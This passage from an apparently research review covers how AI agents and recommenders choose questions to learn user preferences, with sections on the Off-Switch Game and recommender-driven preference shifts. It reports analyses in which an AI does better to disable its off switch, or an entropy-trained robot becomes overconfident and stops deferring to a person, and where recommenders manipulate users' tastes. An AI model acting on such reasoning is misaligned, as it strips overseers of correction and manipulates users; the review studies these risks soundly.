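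Bıyık and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop. The robot subtracts a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. They prove that this is optimal, but the proof compares stopping only with lists of questions fixed in advance. A robot that chooses each question after hearing the last answer can sometimes do better. Suppose 2% of owners want special handling for glass, in one of two equally common ways. Asking whether the owner wants special handling has an expected gain of 0.098 nats. Asking which way they prefer has an expected gain of only 0.014, because everyone else answers at random. If the penalty is 0.1 nats per question, the robot stops under this rule. But asking the first question, and the second only after a "yes", gains an average of 0.112 nats for an average penalty of 0.102. The loss from stopping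 is tiny in this example, but the same flaw can make the robot stop before it reaches a question that matters a great deal to a few people.

All these robots model an owner's preferences as a weighted sum of listed features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) relaxed this assumption by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can represent many shapes of preference. This flexibility reduces the risk of confidently fitting the wrong kind of preference. The robot still chose its comparisons actively, and the paper reports that it learned efficiently in simulations and a user study.

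### Twenty Questions without training

A language model can ask about almost anything, but it doesn't start with a list of possible users or a table of how they would answer. BED-LLM creates both at each turn. In the Twenty Questions version, the model proposes about 15 things the secret could be and 15 questions it could ask. It then predicts the probability of each answer for every pairing. These probabilities are enough to calculate each question's expected information gain, and the system asks the question with the largest.

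The system needs to check its list of possibilities before using it. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the secret person was a man associated with civil rights or social justice, yet its 15 candidates included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. In another game, the researchers sampled 200 candidates one at a time, and most of the samples were the same few famous people. BED-LLM therefore asks the model for a single list of varied candidates, and discards any candidate for which the model gives an earlier answer a probability below 0.2. It treats the remaining candidates as equally likely.

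Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things, without giving the questioner those lists. A game counted as a success if the questioner's best guess at the end was right, so the test measured accuracy directly. The table shows averages over the six models, and the individual results have standard errors of up to 5 points.

| How the system picks a question | Checks candidates against earlier answers? | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
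|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes one directly | No | 35.8% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| Expected information gain | No | 33.3% | 29.3% | 17.8% |
| Model picks from the candidate questions | Yes | 50.2% | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| Most unpredictable answer | Yes | 76.2% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| Expected information gain (BED-LLM) | Yes | 85.5% | 74.3% | 52.3% |

The last two rows show the effect of the term that removes noise. Including it raised success by 13 points on average and helped every model on every set. This gain is larger than one might expect, since most answers in Twenty Questions follow from the secret. But some questions, such as whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal, still waste a turn.

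Checking the candidates mattered even more. Without the check, expected information gain succeeded in 27% of games on average, compared with 71% with it and 30% for a model that wrote its own question. Calculating the gain exactly did not help when the belief contradicted what the agent had already heard. An entropy reward computed from a belief taken straight from a language model would presumably be no more informative than a question chosen with that belief.

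In these games, a separate copy of the same language model gave the answers, so the questioner was unusually good at predicting them. BED-LLM kept its advantage when the researchers paired different models. Its main drawback is that it is slow. In a run of 100 animal games, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 89 seconds per game with BED-LLM, compared with 16 seconds when it wrote its questions directly.

The check would also need to change for the tutor. If 10% of storytelling students say they want to build something, the probability of that answer is below the 0.2 threshold, so a single "yes" permanently rules out "storytelling". The tutor would then assign "hands-on" a probability of 1, where Bayes' rule gives 0.9, and would misjudge one in ten storytelling students after one question. Discarding candidates works better for secrets with definite answers than for preferences, which people report less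 reliably.

Choudhury and colleagues tested preferences with 200 simulated film fans. OpenAI's o3 model wrote each fan's profile from a real person's ratings in the MovieLens dataset. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films after each answer, and the model playing the fan rated the films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those of a model that wrote its own questions, most clearly when the questioner and the fan were different kinds of model. Choosing questions for the unpredictability of their answers did not improve on the model's own questions, as the ice cream example would suggest.

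These ratings measure fit to a written profile, and the judge was the same model that had answered the questions. The researchers could have run a stricter test with the MovieLens data by leaving some of each person's real ratings out of the profile and checking whether the system predicted them.

### Questions for real newspaper readers

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested OPEN, a system that recommends news articles, with people who judged the results themselves. OPEN divided the work between a language model and a conventional statistical model. GPT-4 first listed ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. Each question compared two imaginary articles with two features each, which allows 990 different comparisons. The statistical model chose the comparison with the largest expected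 information gain, and GPT-4 turned it into an ordinary question with example articles. After the reader chose, the statistical model updated its belief about how much each feature mattered.

The main comparison was with the method from Li and colleagues' *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), which simply instructs a language model to ask informative questions. Between 39 and 48 people tried each combination of questioning and prediction method. They answered questions for five minutes and then made 15 choices, each between two real *New York Times* articles. The researchers used these choices to measure how much prediction accuracy had improved since the start, giving more credit for earlier improvement.

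Handa and colleagues found that the same statistical model predicted readers' choices better after questions from OPEN than after comparisons that GPT-4 chose. The statistical model also predicted choices better than GPT-4 did when both used OPEN's questions. Part of the system's success therefore came from keeping an explicit belief, which fits the result of BED-LLM's check on its candidates. Wording also mattered, since predictions were worse when readers had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves.

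With 15 choices per reader, one reader's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 points. Averaging over 44 readers reduces this to about 2 points, but differences between readers add to it, so the study could detect only fairly large effects. It also covered only news articles and one language model, GPT-4. Its accuracy test is still close to what a developer of the tutor would want, because the labels came from each person's later choices and the system did not need them while asking questions.

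The study also gives a reason to prefer comparisons to direct questions. The researchers asked readers to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted the readers' choices poorly. A tutor that asks students which style they prefer might have the same trouble. It could instead show each student two short lesson openings and let them pick one.

### When the best-informed agent gives the wrong advice

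OPEN's readers were choosing articles, so everything it learned about their tastes could affect a recommendation. In other tasks, some facts about the user make no difference. Suppose a shop sells two grey laptops, one fast and one with a long battery life. Half of the buyers need the battery life, and the buyers' favourite colours are spread evenly over eight options. An assistant that includes both facts in the user's type starts with 2.77 nats of uncertainty. Asking about colour removes 2.08 nats, and asking about battery life removes 0.69. If the assistant can ask only one question and chooses it by expected information gain, it asks about colour. It then recommends the right laptop half of the time, no more often than if it had asked nothing. An entropy reward would still give it three quarters of the total available reward for learning the colour.

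The *value of information* measures how much an answer is expected to improve the final decision:

$$\text{VOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, \max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x,u) \mid a] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x,u)]$$

Here $x$ is a recommendation and $U(x,u)$ is how good it is for a user of type $u$. If the right laptop is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the best recommendation without asking is worth 0.5. After the question about battery life, the best recommendation is worth 1, so that question has a value of 0.5. The colour question has a value of 0.

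A developer can fix this example by leaving colour out of the user type. The colour question then has an expected information gain of zero, like the ice cream question. Choudhury and colleagues similarly suggest that a coding assistant treat the output the user wants as the hidden variable, instead of the code itself, since many different programs do the same job. But the two measures can still differ when every fact matters. Suppose half of the buyers need a long battery life and, independently, half need an extra port. A wrong guess about the battery costs the buyer 200 euros, and a wrong guess about the port costs 10. Each question removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty, but the battery question is worth 100 euros and the port question 5.

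The value of information has its own weakness: it can give no value to a useful question if the agent considers one question at a time. In the earlier example, where a lesson is worth 1 in the right style and −1 in the wrong one, a tutor with a belief of 0.9 in storytelling gained nothing from one more 90% reliable question. The first question becomes useful if the tutor can ask a second one like it. The answer to the first is "no" 18% of the time, which leaves the belief at 0.5/0.5, and the second question then raises the expected value of the lesson from 0 to 0.8. The pair is therefore worth 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.14 points. A tutor that looks only one question ahead and counts only value would never ask the first question, even though its expected information gain is 0.15 nats.

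Calculating the value of information also requires someone to specify how good each action is for each user type. For a laptop, these values might come from prices and reviews. For a lesson, someone must estimate how much worse a hands-on lesson is for a student who prefers storytelling, which is harder than estimating how that student answers questions. A developer who has no idea of these values may reasonably use information gain instead, and define the user type to leave out facts known not to matter.

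### Asking about differences that matter

Another form of this problem arises in robotics, where many different sets of weights on speed, safety and comfort can lead a robot to take exactly the same path, so a question that distinguishes between those sets is wasted. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 sets of weights at random for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the resulting paths differed from the ideal by only a few distinct amounts.

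Their alternative uses *regret*, the cost of following the best path for one set of weights when another set is true, as a multiple of the lowest possible cost. For two sets of weights, $w$ and $v$, the robot calculates

$$P(w)\,P(v)\,\big(r(w,v) + r(v,w)\big)$$

where $r(w,v)$ is the regret if the robot acts on $w$ but $v$ is true. It finds the pair with the highest score and asks the user to choose between the two best paths. In the laptop shop, two buyers who differ only in favourite colour have the same best laptop, so confusing them costs nothing extra and the question about battery life wins. Such pairs of paths also tend to differ visibly, which makes the choice easier for the user.

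Wilde and colleagues report that their robot learned good behaviour with fewer questions than a leading alternative, and that the questions were easier to answer. They judged the robot by the quality of its path rather than its certainty about the weights. But all the users were simulated, so the claim that the questions were easier depends on an assumption about how people choose. Calculating regret also requires finding the best behaviour for any set of weights, which can be slow or impossible for complex tasks.

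Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid that requirement by letting the developer choose a measure $f$ of how similarly two possible preferences would behave. The agent asks the question that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \sim b_{q,a}}\big[f(w,w')\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is over pairs of possible preferences drawn from the belief after the answer, and $f$ compares the two preferences in each pair. In the laptop shop, $f$ could be 1 if both buyers should get the same laptop and 0 if not. Its average is then one half before any question, still one half after the question about colour, and 1 after the question about battery life. Expected information gain is a special case of this formula, given by a suitable choice of $f$.

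They compared three versions of $f$ with expected information gain when an agent learns preferences in one setting and uses them in another:

- In an artificial task, the preferences depended on 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the second setting. The researchers tried 50 sets of true preferences.
- In a simulated feeding task, the agent learned where to hold a spoon using one robot arm and then controlled a different arm. This test had 100 runs.
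- In a writing task, the agent learned from comments on a veterinary forum and had to judge comments on a philosophy forum. The comments came from real people, but the 50 sets of preferences about writing were random numbers.

The new rules beat expected information gain on all three. But they had an advantage beyond the formula, because $f$ contained examples from the second setting, while expected information gain took no account of where the agent would use what it learned. A fairer comparison would have measured information gain about choices in that second setting. The results do show how much a developer can gain by telling the agent what the preferences will be used for. On the writing task, the agent whose $f$ was the ranking measure did worse on that measure than the agent whose $f$ compared predicted answers. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents looked only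 one question ahead.

Simulated answers hide the fact that this method, like the entropy reward, can reward an agent for a wrong belief. The user's true preference is unknown, so the second draw, $w'$, stands in for it. If the agent is certain that every buyer needs a fast laptop, any two draws agree and the score is perfect, whether or not the buyer needs one. The value of information has the same problem when the agent computes it from its own belief. None of these rules can detect a wrong belief, though they can stop the agent from asking about irrelevant things.

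### Asking without a bonus, and deferring to the user

In an *assistance game*, an agent and a person share a reward that depends on preferences only the person knows. The agent gets no bonus for learning them. An agent recommending laptops asks about battery life because the answer helps it recommend a better one, and it stops when another question would bother the buyer more than it would help. A tutor rewarded this way would have no reason to ask leading questions, since a wrong belief about the student would lead to a worse lesson.

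Using the shared reward does not remove the problem of labels. An agent that plans with a fixed user model can estimate the shared reward from its belief about the user, but it will serve the user badly if that belief is wrong. Training an agent on the shared reward requires a grounded reward, or something close to one, because the developer has to observe something that depends on the person's real preferences, such as how much a student learned.

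*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 to the person with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. A person who knows what they want will allow a good action and stop a bad one.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the person | Gain from waiting |
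|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The gain from waiting comes entirely from the chance that the person will stop a mistake, so it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $10(p - e)$ and acting at once is worth $10(2p - 1)$. The robot should therefore wait only if $e < 1 - p$, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot believes itself to be. It should wait for someone who errs less than 40% of the time when $p = 0.6$, but only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time when $p = 0.99$. These figures assume a simple kind of error. The original analysis assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's belief and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to arbitrary forms and shows that the robot's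 choice depends on just five statistics.

A robot with good reason to be certain loses little by not waiting, but unjustified certainty is dangerous. Suppose such actions are good only 60% of the time, but training on an entropy reward has pushed the robot's belief from 0.6 to 0.99, for a reward of 0.62 nats. The robot now expects to gain only 0.1 from waiting, so if the penalty for waiting is 0.5, it acts at once. Acting is actually worth 2 on average, while waiting would have been worth 5.5. The entropy reward has made the robot's belief wrong and removed its reason to let the person correct it. A log-accuracy reward would have penalized the same change by 1.18 nats on average.

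Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference either. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI may each see things that the other can't. The AI has no incentive to defer if it sees everything the person sees, but it can always defer if the person sees everything it sees. When each has private information, the AI may do better to disable its off switch even if the person is rational, because the person, lacking the AI's information, might stop a good action. Simple attempts to restore the incentive may backfire, according to the paper. The tutor should therefore give a student's objection the most weight when it concerns something only the student can know, such as how they like to learn, and less when it concerns whether an experiment will work.

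## What deployed systems can and cannot show

As of October 2026, no developer of a deployed AI assistant appears to have said publicly that it trained the assistant with a reward for reducing uncertainty about its users. The lack of such statements is weak evidence about whether any developer has done so, because companies rarely publish the full reward used to train a product, and users can't infer it from the assistant's behaviour. An assistant that asks many questions may do so because of human ratings, example conversations or an instruction in its prompt.

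Developers of recommender systems have disclosed slightly more. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) mentions that engineers and data scientists at Microsoft built the reward for an image recommender by hand, over years of trial and error. An outsider can't tell from that history what the reward favours. Google researchers have published the formula for a bonus that they tested on live users, but they say only that the reward it multiplies is user feedback.

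The best available evidence therefore comes from adaptive tests and recommender systems, which are both similar to the tutor. Adaptive tests choose questions to reduce uncertainty about a person, and their developers can check the results. Recommender systems influence the people they learn about, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

### Tests that choose the next question

A computerized adaptive test picks each question using the answers so far. Many estimate a single level of ability, but diagnostic versions classify each of several skills as mastered or not, as *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) explains for introductory physics. With $K$ skills there are $2^K$ profiles, and the test assigns a probability to each, just as the tutor does for learning styles. *Bayesian Active Questionnaire Design for Cause-of-Death Assignment Using Verbal Autopsies* (2023) credits the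 entropy rule for these tests to Tatsuoka (2002) and Tatsuoka and Ferguson (2003), and related rules based on KL divergence to Xu and colleagues (2003) and Cheng (2009).

*Probabilistic Models for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2017) describes a test that updates its probabilities for the test taker's skills after each answer, then selects the remaining question with the largest expected information gain.

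Suppose a pupil has a 50% chance of being able to add fractions and, independently, a 50% chance of being able to understand word problems. Pupils with all the skills that a question needs get it right 90% of the time, and the others guess right 20% of the time. The test starts with a question on adding fractions because its expected information gain is higher. What it should ask next depends on the answer:

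| Question | Gain at the start (nats) | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fractions | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Word problem with fractions | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

If the pupil answers correctly, the test moves on to the word problem, which needs both skills. If not, it gives another question on adding fractions, because the pupil would probably fail the word problem whether or not they understand such problems.

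*Termination Rules for Variable-Length CD-CAT From the Information Theory Perspective* states this approach's assumption that lower entropy means a more accurate classification. As with the tutor, this is true only if the belief is calibrated.

### How much shorter the tests become

Most figures on test length come from tests that measure a single level and stop once the standard error is small enough. Reducing the standard error also reduces entropy. If the belief follows a normal distribution, halving the standard error lowers entropy by 0.69 nats.

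*Graded Response Model Analysis and Computer Adaptive Test Simulation* tested an adaptive version of a seven-question depression scale. Among 10,000 simulated people, it needed 3.7 questions on average, and its scores correlated at 0.88 with the true levels, compared with 0.91 for all seven questions. With 248 real people, an average of 3.6 questions gave scores that correlated at 0.96 with the full scale. This higher figure doesn't show greater accuracy, because true levels are known only in the simulation and the full scale is itself imperfect.

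Other adaptive tests show similar savings. In simulations for *Quality of life item banks for type 2 diabetes*, adaptive testing cut the number of questions by 24% to 65% at high precision and by 48% to 79% at moderate precision. *Improving patient-reported outcome measure scoring in shoulder trials* applied the method to data from two trials that used a 12-question scale. Patients needed a median of 4 questions at the start of one trial and 9 at the last follow-up of the other. By that follow-up, patients had recovered to very different degrees, and the scale needs more questions for people at the extremes.

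### Why certainty is safer in a test

An adaptive test uses fixed questions that many people have already answered. *The Development, Deployment, and Evaluation of the CLEFT-Q Computerized Adaptive Test* covers a questionnaire for people born with a cleft lip or palate. It calibrated each of the questionnaire's eight scales on between 1,443 and 2,301 people, then checked the adaptive scores on separate data.

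This kind of calibration doesn't require knowing anyone's true level. When thousands of people answer the same questions, a statistical model can estimate the questions' difficulty and the people's levels at the same time. A tutor that writes new questions each time can't calibrate them this way, because it never collects thousands of answers to the same question.

An adaptive test has little opportunity to change the skill it measures during one sitting, and nobody trains it to become certain. Adaptive tests are therefore good evidence for selecting questions by expected information gain, but not for training an agent on an entropy reward.

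Test developers' method for adding new questions might also help with the tutor. In *An Adaptive Design for Item Parameter Online Estimation and Q-Matrix Online Calibration*, examinees whose skills the test has already estimated answer a new question, and their answers show which skills the question requires. A developer could test the leading question about building something in the same way. Suppose scripted neutral questions have identified 20 students as preferring stories. If the user model expects two of them to say yes to the leading question but about 19 do, the developer would discover the error without labels, as long as the neutral questions are sound. If students misdescribe how they learn best, both the old and the new questions will give wrong results.

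### When the model of the questions is wrong

*Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank* (Luo and Yang, 2024) simulated tests that used difficulties predicted from each question's features instead of difficulties calibrated from people's answers. The scores were less accurate, but a few extra questions made up for this, and fewer were needed when the predictions were better.

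That is reassuring about errors that differ from question to question. In the model Luo and Yang use as a baseline, the chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If 20 difficulties are each off by about 0.5 in random directions, the errors mostly cancel and shift the ability estimate by roughly 0.11. But if every difficulty is set 0.5 too high, the test overestimates everyone's ability by 0.5, however many questions it has, and its standard error is as small as if the difficulties were right. The tutor's user model makes this more serious error with leading questions, because it overstates the evidence for "hands-on" every time a student agrees.

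A well-built test can end with an uncertain score and report that uncertainty. In the diabetes simulations, the tests usually reached their precision target for people at moderate levels, but less often for people at the extremes, where they had fewer suitable questions. Readers can see from the larger standard error that those scores are less precise. An entropy reward would penalize a tutor for reporting the same uncertainty.

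### Russell's claim about predictable users

Recommender systems affect the behaviour they learn from, a problem that tests mostly avoid. In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms typically maximize the probability that users click. He claims that the best way to do this is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, since the algorithm can then show users items they are likely to click on. A 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes this argument and asks for evidence.

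A feed rewarded for clicks can gain from a viewer becoming more predictable. If a viewer is equally likely to want cooking or football, a feed that shows one video gets a click half of the time. If the viewer comes to want cooking 90% of the time, the feed can get a click 90% of the time by showing cooking. A viewer who ignores every video is also predictable but produces no clicks. A reward for clicks therefore favours predictability only where it leads to clicks, whereas an entropy reward would favour certainty about either viewer.

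Clicks were also no longer YouTube's main target when Russell's book came out in 2019. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube switched to watch time and session length around 2011–2012. The argument can still hold after this change, because a platform can also show predictable viewers videos they will watch to the end.

Simulations show that the incentive can work as Russell describes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares recommenders trained with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The table gives the results for training with access to the simulated users' true behaviour.

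| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users developed under this recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without the penalty looks better if the developer measures only how satisfied users are at the time. Its recommendations were worth almost nothing when judged by the preferences users started with. But the researchers programmed how the simulated preferences change, so these numbers can't show how easily real preferences change.

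People's choices can also narrow when no algorithm is rewarded for steering them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates recommenders that periodically retrain on choices they have influenced. When users followed recommendations at a fixed rate, the variety in each person's consumption fell over time for every recommender and dataset. If real users became more predictable, that alone wouldn't show that someone had rewarded an algorithm for making them so.

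### What field experiments show about influence

Recommendations influence what real people do. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment on the film site MovieLens in which recommending films increased consumption more than exposure alone did.

A much larger experiment shows how a recommender can respond to behaviour it caused. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a ranking boost to short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It randomly chose 10% of users for the boost, which applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once one reminder appeared. The researchers analysed 100,000 users with the boost and 100,000 without it. About 18.5% of those with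 the boost received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after it ended. The researchers think the platform had underestimated some viewers' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it had little data on their behaviour that could correct the mistake. The campaign produced that data, and the algorithm then changed the viewers' feeds.

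If this explanation is right, an entropy reward would have helped little before the campaign, because a system that is already confident that a viewer doesn't care about celebrities has little entropy left to remove. Such a system needs a different incentive to test its confident beliefs.

If the 2.18% increase in use is an average over everyone assigned to the boost, and the boost worked only through the extra 16% who saw a reminder, those people's use rose by about 13% of an average user's. That is a lot for one video of less than thirty seconds. A lasting change in the feed could explain it, but another platform should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the number. The original platform also didn't tell the researchers how large the boost was.

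Random assignment makes it likely that the campaign caused the extra use, but it does not show that viewers were already interested in celebrities. Some may have acquired that interest from the new feed. More generally, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed by themselves, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

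### Whether users have become more predictable

A recommendation can influence someone without making them more predictable, for example by introducing them to an unfamiliar subject. To test Russell's claim that recommendations make people more predictable, researchers would have to measure predictability over time, which is difficult.

A common method estimates the entropy $S$ of a person's next choice given their earlier ones. It then uses Fano's inequality to find an upper limit $\Pi$ on how often any algorithm could predict that choice from a catalogue of $N$ items:

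$$S = -\Pi \ln \Pi - (1-\Pi)\ln(1-\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\ln(N-1)$$

The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that this method systematically overestimates predictability for recommender systems, whose catalogues can contain hundreds of millions of items. Take a viewer who is equally likely to choose any of 20 videos. No algorithm can predict the next choice more than 5% of the time. The formula puts this limit at 5% if the catalogue contains only those 20 videos, 50% if it contains 100, and 86% if it contains 100 million. A growing platform could therefore appear to be making its users more predictable when their behaviour hasn't changed. The review describes a newer version that avoids this overestimate by considering a list of recommendations instead of a single one.

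*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Barrier-to-Exit, a measure meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences, has risen over time in Amazon's book recommendations. This question is close to Russell's, but even a clear rise wouldn't show that Amazon had rewarded its system for certainty. Over the years, Amazon changed its algorithm, its catalogue grew and different people joined, and any of these could move the measure.

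### Live experiments that reward discovery

Some platforms have deliberately explored users' interests, with good results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested several methods on a Google platform with billions of users. Their main method changes the reward for a recommendation:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 4R & \text{if it leads to the discovery of a new interest} \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

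$R$ is the discounted user feedback that follows the recommendation, and it is zero if the user doesn't respond to the item. An interest counts as new if the item's topic differs from the topics of everything the user interacted with in the past seven days. Because the formula multiplies $R$ instead of adding a fixed bonus, a surprising video that the user ignores earns no reward.

In a six-week live test, this reward significantly improved the platform's measure of users' enjoyment. Users also came back on more days and interacted with more topics than the control group, and the difference in topics grew during the test.

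Chen and colleagues also tried making recommendations more random by rewarding the entropy of the *recommendations*. In offline tests, one setting produced about the same diversity of topics as the discovery reward, but in the live test it did slightly worse than the ordinary system. Evidently, variety alone wasn't what users enjoyed. Rewarding the discovery of new content providers instead of new topics didn't help either, so the kind of discovery being rewarded mattered.

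The successful reward is closer to a grounded reward than to an entropy reward. It doesn't use a label for the user's true interests, but it depends on the user's real response to each suggestion, so the agent earns nothing for becoming confident about an interest if the user ignores the video. However, the reward doesn't distinguish between finding an interest and creating one.

The entropy of the topics people interacted with also rose in the test, which goes against the idea that optimizing for engagement must narrow people's behaviour. Higher topic entropy isn't quite the same as being less predictable, though. A viewer who strictly alternates between cooking and football has a topic entropy of 0.69 nats, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict the next choice.

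Ordinary live tests can miss some benefits of exploration because the control group may also see the good new videos that another group's exploration uncovers. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su et al., 2024) therefore uses experiments that also measure how exploration changes the pool of videos, and it connects growth in this pool to users' long-term experience. This is evidence about the value of trying out videos, which is different from the value of learning what a particular user likes.

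More recent systems use language models to suggest new interests. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) notes that earlier exploration models learned from changes of interest that the existing system had already produced, so they remained inside its feedback loop. A language model can suggest a connection between interests that isn't in that data. That paper and two later ones, *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) and *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025), report that their recommendations were more novel and better than those of existing models in live tests.

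*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports another Google test in more detail. A language model summarized each user's interests and suggested related new ones. Over more than 30 days, watch time and the number of topics that users engaged with both rose by 0.04%. Videos chosen for the new interests appeared 41% less often than those for known interests, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they did. The researchers take this as a sign that the platform shows too little novel content. However, the platform's ranking system may have selected only the most promising novel videos, in which case showing more of them would lower the average rate at which users watch them.

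They also checked the user model by asking people, which is rare in this literature. Thousands of users saw a description of an interest alongside three videos they remembered watching. Over 80% thought the description matched the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% expressed a strong interest in seeing more. A developer could survey an assistant's users in the same way. To check calibration, they would also have to record the confidence the user model assigned to each description.

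### What usage records cannot settle

None of these studies isolates the effect of a reward for certainty. Suppose a viewer watches cooking and football equally in January but cooking 90% of the time in June. The user model becomes more certain, which would earn an entropy reward. But the same viewing record could result if the viewer had always preferred cooking, if the football season had ended, or if the platform had stopped offering football.

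A platform could learn more by filling a small share of the feed with randomly chosen items. If the viewer watches football as often as before when it appears, the platform has changed what it shows but not the viewer's taste. If the viewer now skips football, their taste has changed, and the platform would need a randomly chosen control group to find out whether its recommendations caused the change.

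Asking people directly can also help. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that members of a film platform predicted their own ratings better than recommender systems did. The evidence covers only 551 predictions from 277 enthusiasts, or 2.1% of all the predictions members made, because most predictions had no later rating to compare with. The paper proposes a field experiment that randomly varies whether a platform asks for such predictions and whether it uses the answers.

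An assistant's developer could add another random assignment, giving each user either a version trained with an entropy reward or an otherwise identical version trained without it. Each user would state a preference before the first conversation and later make a choice without the assistant's help. Comparing the two groups would show whether the reward made the user model more accurate, made it more confident but no more accurate, or changed what people chose. Outside researchers could analyse the results, but only the developer can train the two versions and decide who gets which.
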